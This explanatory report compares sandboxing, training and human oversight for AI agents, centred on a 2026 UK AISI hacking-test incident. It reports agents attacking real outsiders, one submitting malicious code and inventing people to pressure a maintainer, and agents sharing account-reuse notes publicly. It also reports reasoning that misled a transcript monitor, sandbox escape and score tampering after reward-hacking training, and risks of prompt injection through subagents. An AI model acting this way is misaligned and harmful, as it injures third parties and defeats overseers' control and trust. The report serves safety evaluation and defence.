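Another precaution is to have a subagent read the untrusted document and return only a few fixed fields, such as an invoice's date and amount. A date field leaves much less room for malicious text than a summary does. However, Anthropic points out that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than it would have trusted the original document, because it may then act on malicious text that the report passes along.

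### The UK test with an open network

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned what can happen when a sandbox deliberately leaves out the network limit. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. The agents worked in virtual machines with open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

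In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Agents with open network access can also share information through any public website. One agent left public notes explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

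No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so the sandbox worked as AISI had intended. But AISI had wrongly assumed that models with safety training would use an open connection only for the task. It had judged the risk of misuse acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A proxy that allowed downloads and refused submissions would have let the agents get their tools but not submit the malicious code. Monitoring during the runs would also have helped, because the behaviour began on 25 July and general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July. Staff then stopped everything within an hour.

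#### What instructions add

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. Some prompts were also faulty and led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

AISI researchers later tested how much an instruction would have helped (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long runs, a harness periodically replaces the conversation with a summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They simulated its tools so that nothing reached the real internet.

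They first added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer and the network were real. These facts alone made no difference to Mythos 5, which continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 included. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Anthropic's replays of its own incidents showed much the same pattern.

That is a large effect for one short section of text, but a 12% rate of attacks on a real person is far too high. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. At 12%, ten agents in the same position would produce at least one attack about 72% of the time. The prohibition was also in the summary the model had just received, and the effect of such reminders fades, as Anthropic's replays showed.

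When the researchers instead asked Mythos 5 directly about the plan, it needed about four of the added facts to answer, more than half the time, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet the same model would carry on attacking in that situation. This is a good argument for having a separate copy of a model review actions, provided the reviewer sees the evidence itself and not just the agent's reasoning, since that reasoning misled Anthropic's transcript monitor.

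#### What training adds

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges that tempted them to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for holding back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
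| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Training may explain the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, because the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

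Opus 5.5's zero in the table is also more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered the attack wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected the attack to fail. GPT-5.5's restraint therefore depended mostly on outside obstacles, although training was supposed to provide it, and a more capable successor might not expect those obstacles to stop it.

An experiment by Anthropic gives clearer evidence that training matters, because it compared the same model with and without a change in training. Anthropic trained the model on 80 environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model without that training did not behave nearly as badly. Anthropic suspects that milder flaws of this kind in its training environments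 contributed to its real incidents. In the spring, it had flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

Good training can therefore make attacks much rarer, whereas a sandbox doesn't change why a model attacks. But small risks add up over many runs. Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs (0.3%), and at that rate 1,000 equally tempting runs would produce about three attacks.

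### The cost in usefulness

Limits also restrict the great majority of runs, in which nothing would have gone wrong. In AISI's test, closing the network would have restricted 112 well-behaved runs to stop 10 bad ones. That still seems justified, because the people the 10 runs targeted had not agreed to take part and had nothing to gain from the test.

A hacking test without outside tools may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model, which could lead to a careless release. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. AISI resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October, after pausing the riskiest ones for roughly two months. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI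 cybertesting incident* (2026).

Security work also takes people away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during 2026 and paused most new features.

Sometimes a limit makes an agent more useful. Anthropic provides a container for Claude Code so that it can run without a person approving each action. A user who would never let an unconfined agent work overnight might reasonably let a confined one do so, and the confined agent may well get more done than one that has to wait for approval at every step.

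### Which defence to put first

Anthropic advises developers to contain the agent through its environment first, then steer the model's behaviour. AISI (2026) likewise says evaluations must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It calls for limited permissions, human oversight and an emergency shutdown that operators have tested.

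A rough calculation supports this order where a harm is easy to describe. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a year, one in 10,000 is wrong, and a wrong payment could be as large as €1 million. The agent then makes about 10 wrong payments a year, which could cost up to €10 million in total. Training that makes errors ten times rarer leaves one wrong payment a year, which could still cost €1 million. A €500 cap on each payment leaves all 10 errors but limits their total cost to €5,000. The cap blocks few legitimate payments if nearly all of them are under €500, but an agent that buys houses could not do its job under it.

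The case for putting training first is strongest where nobody can write a rule in advance. The model is the only part of the system involved in every decision, including small ones such as which day to book. An agent that asks when it is unsure, or leaves a booking alone because it belongs to someone else, prevents harms that no operator listed. It will also make fewer attempts to find flaws in the sandbox. None of this requires weaker limits. Anthropic uses both training and containment, and treats them as answers to different problems.

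Human oversight is most justified for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo. A person can know things that aren't in any rule or prompt, such as that a customer has just died or a supplier is about to go bankrupt. But people can review actions this carefully only a few times a day, so limits and training have to cover the rest. Anthropic also recommends matching the strength of the isolation to what the user can judge, as it did with Claude Code and Cowork.

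Most organisations should start with the environment for a practical reason too. Retraining a model is slow even for its developer, and Anthropic needed about a month in the spring just to overhaul its training environments. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it at all, but it can change a firewall rule or cancel a credential within hours.
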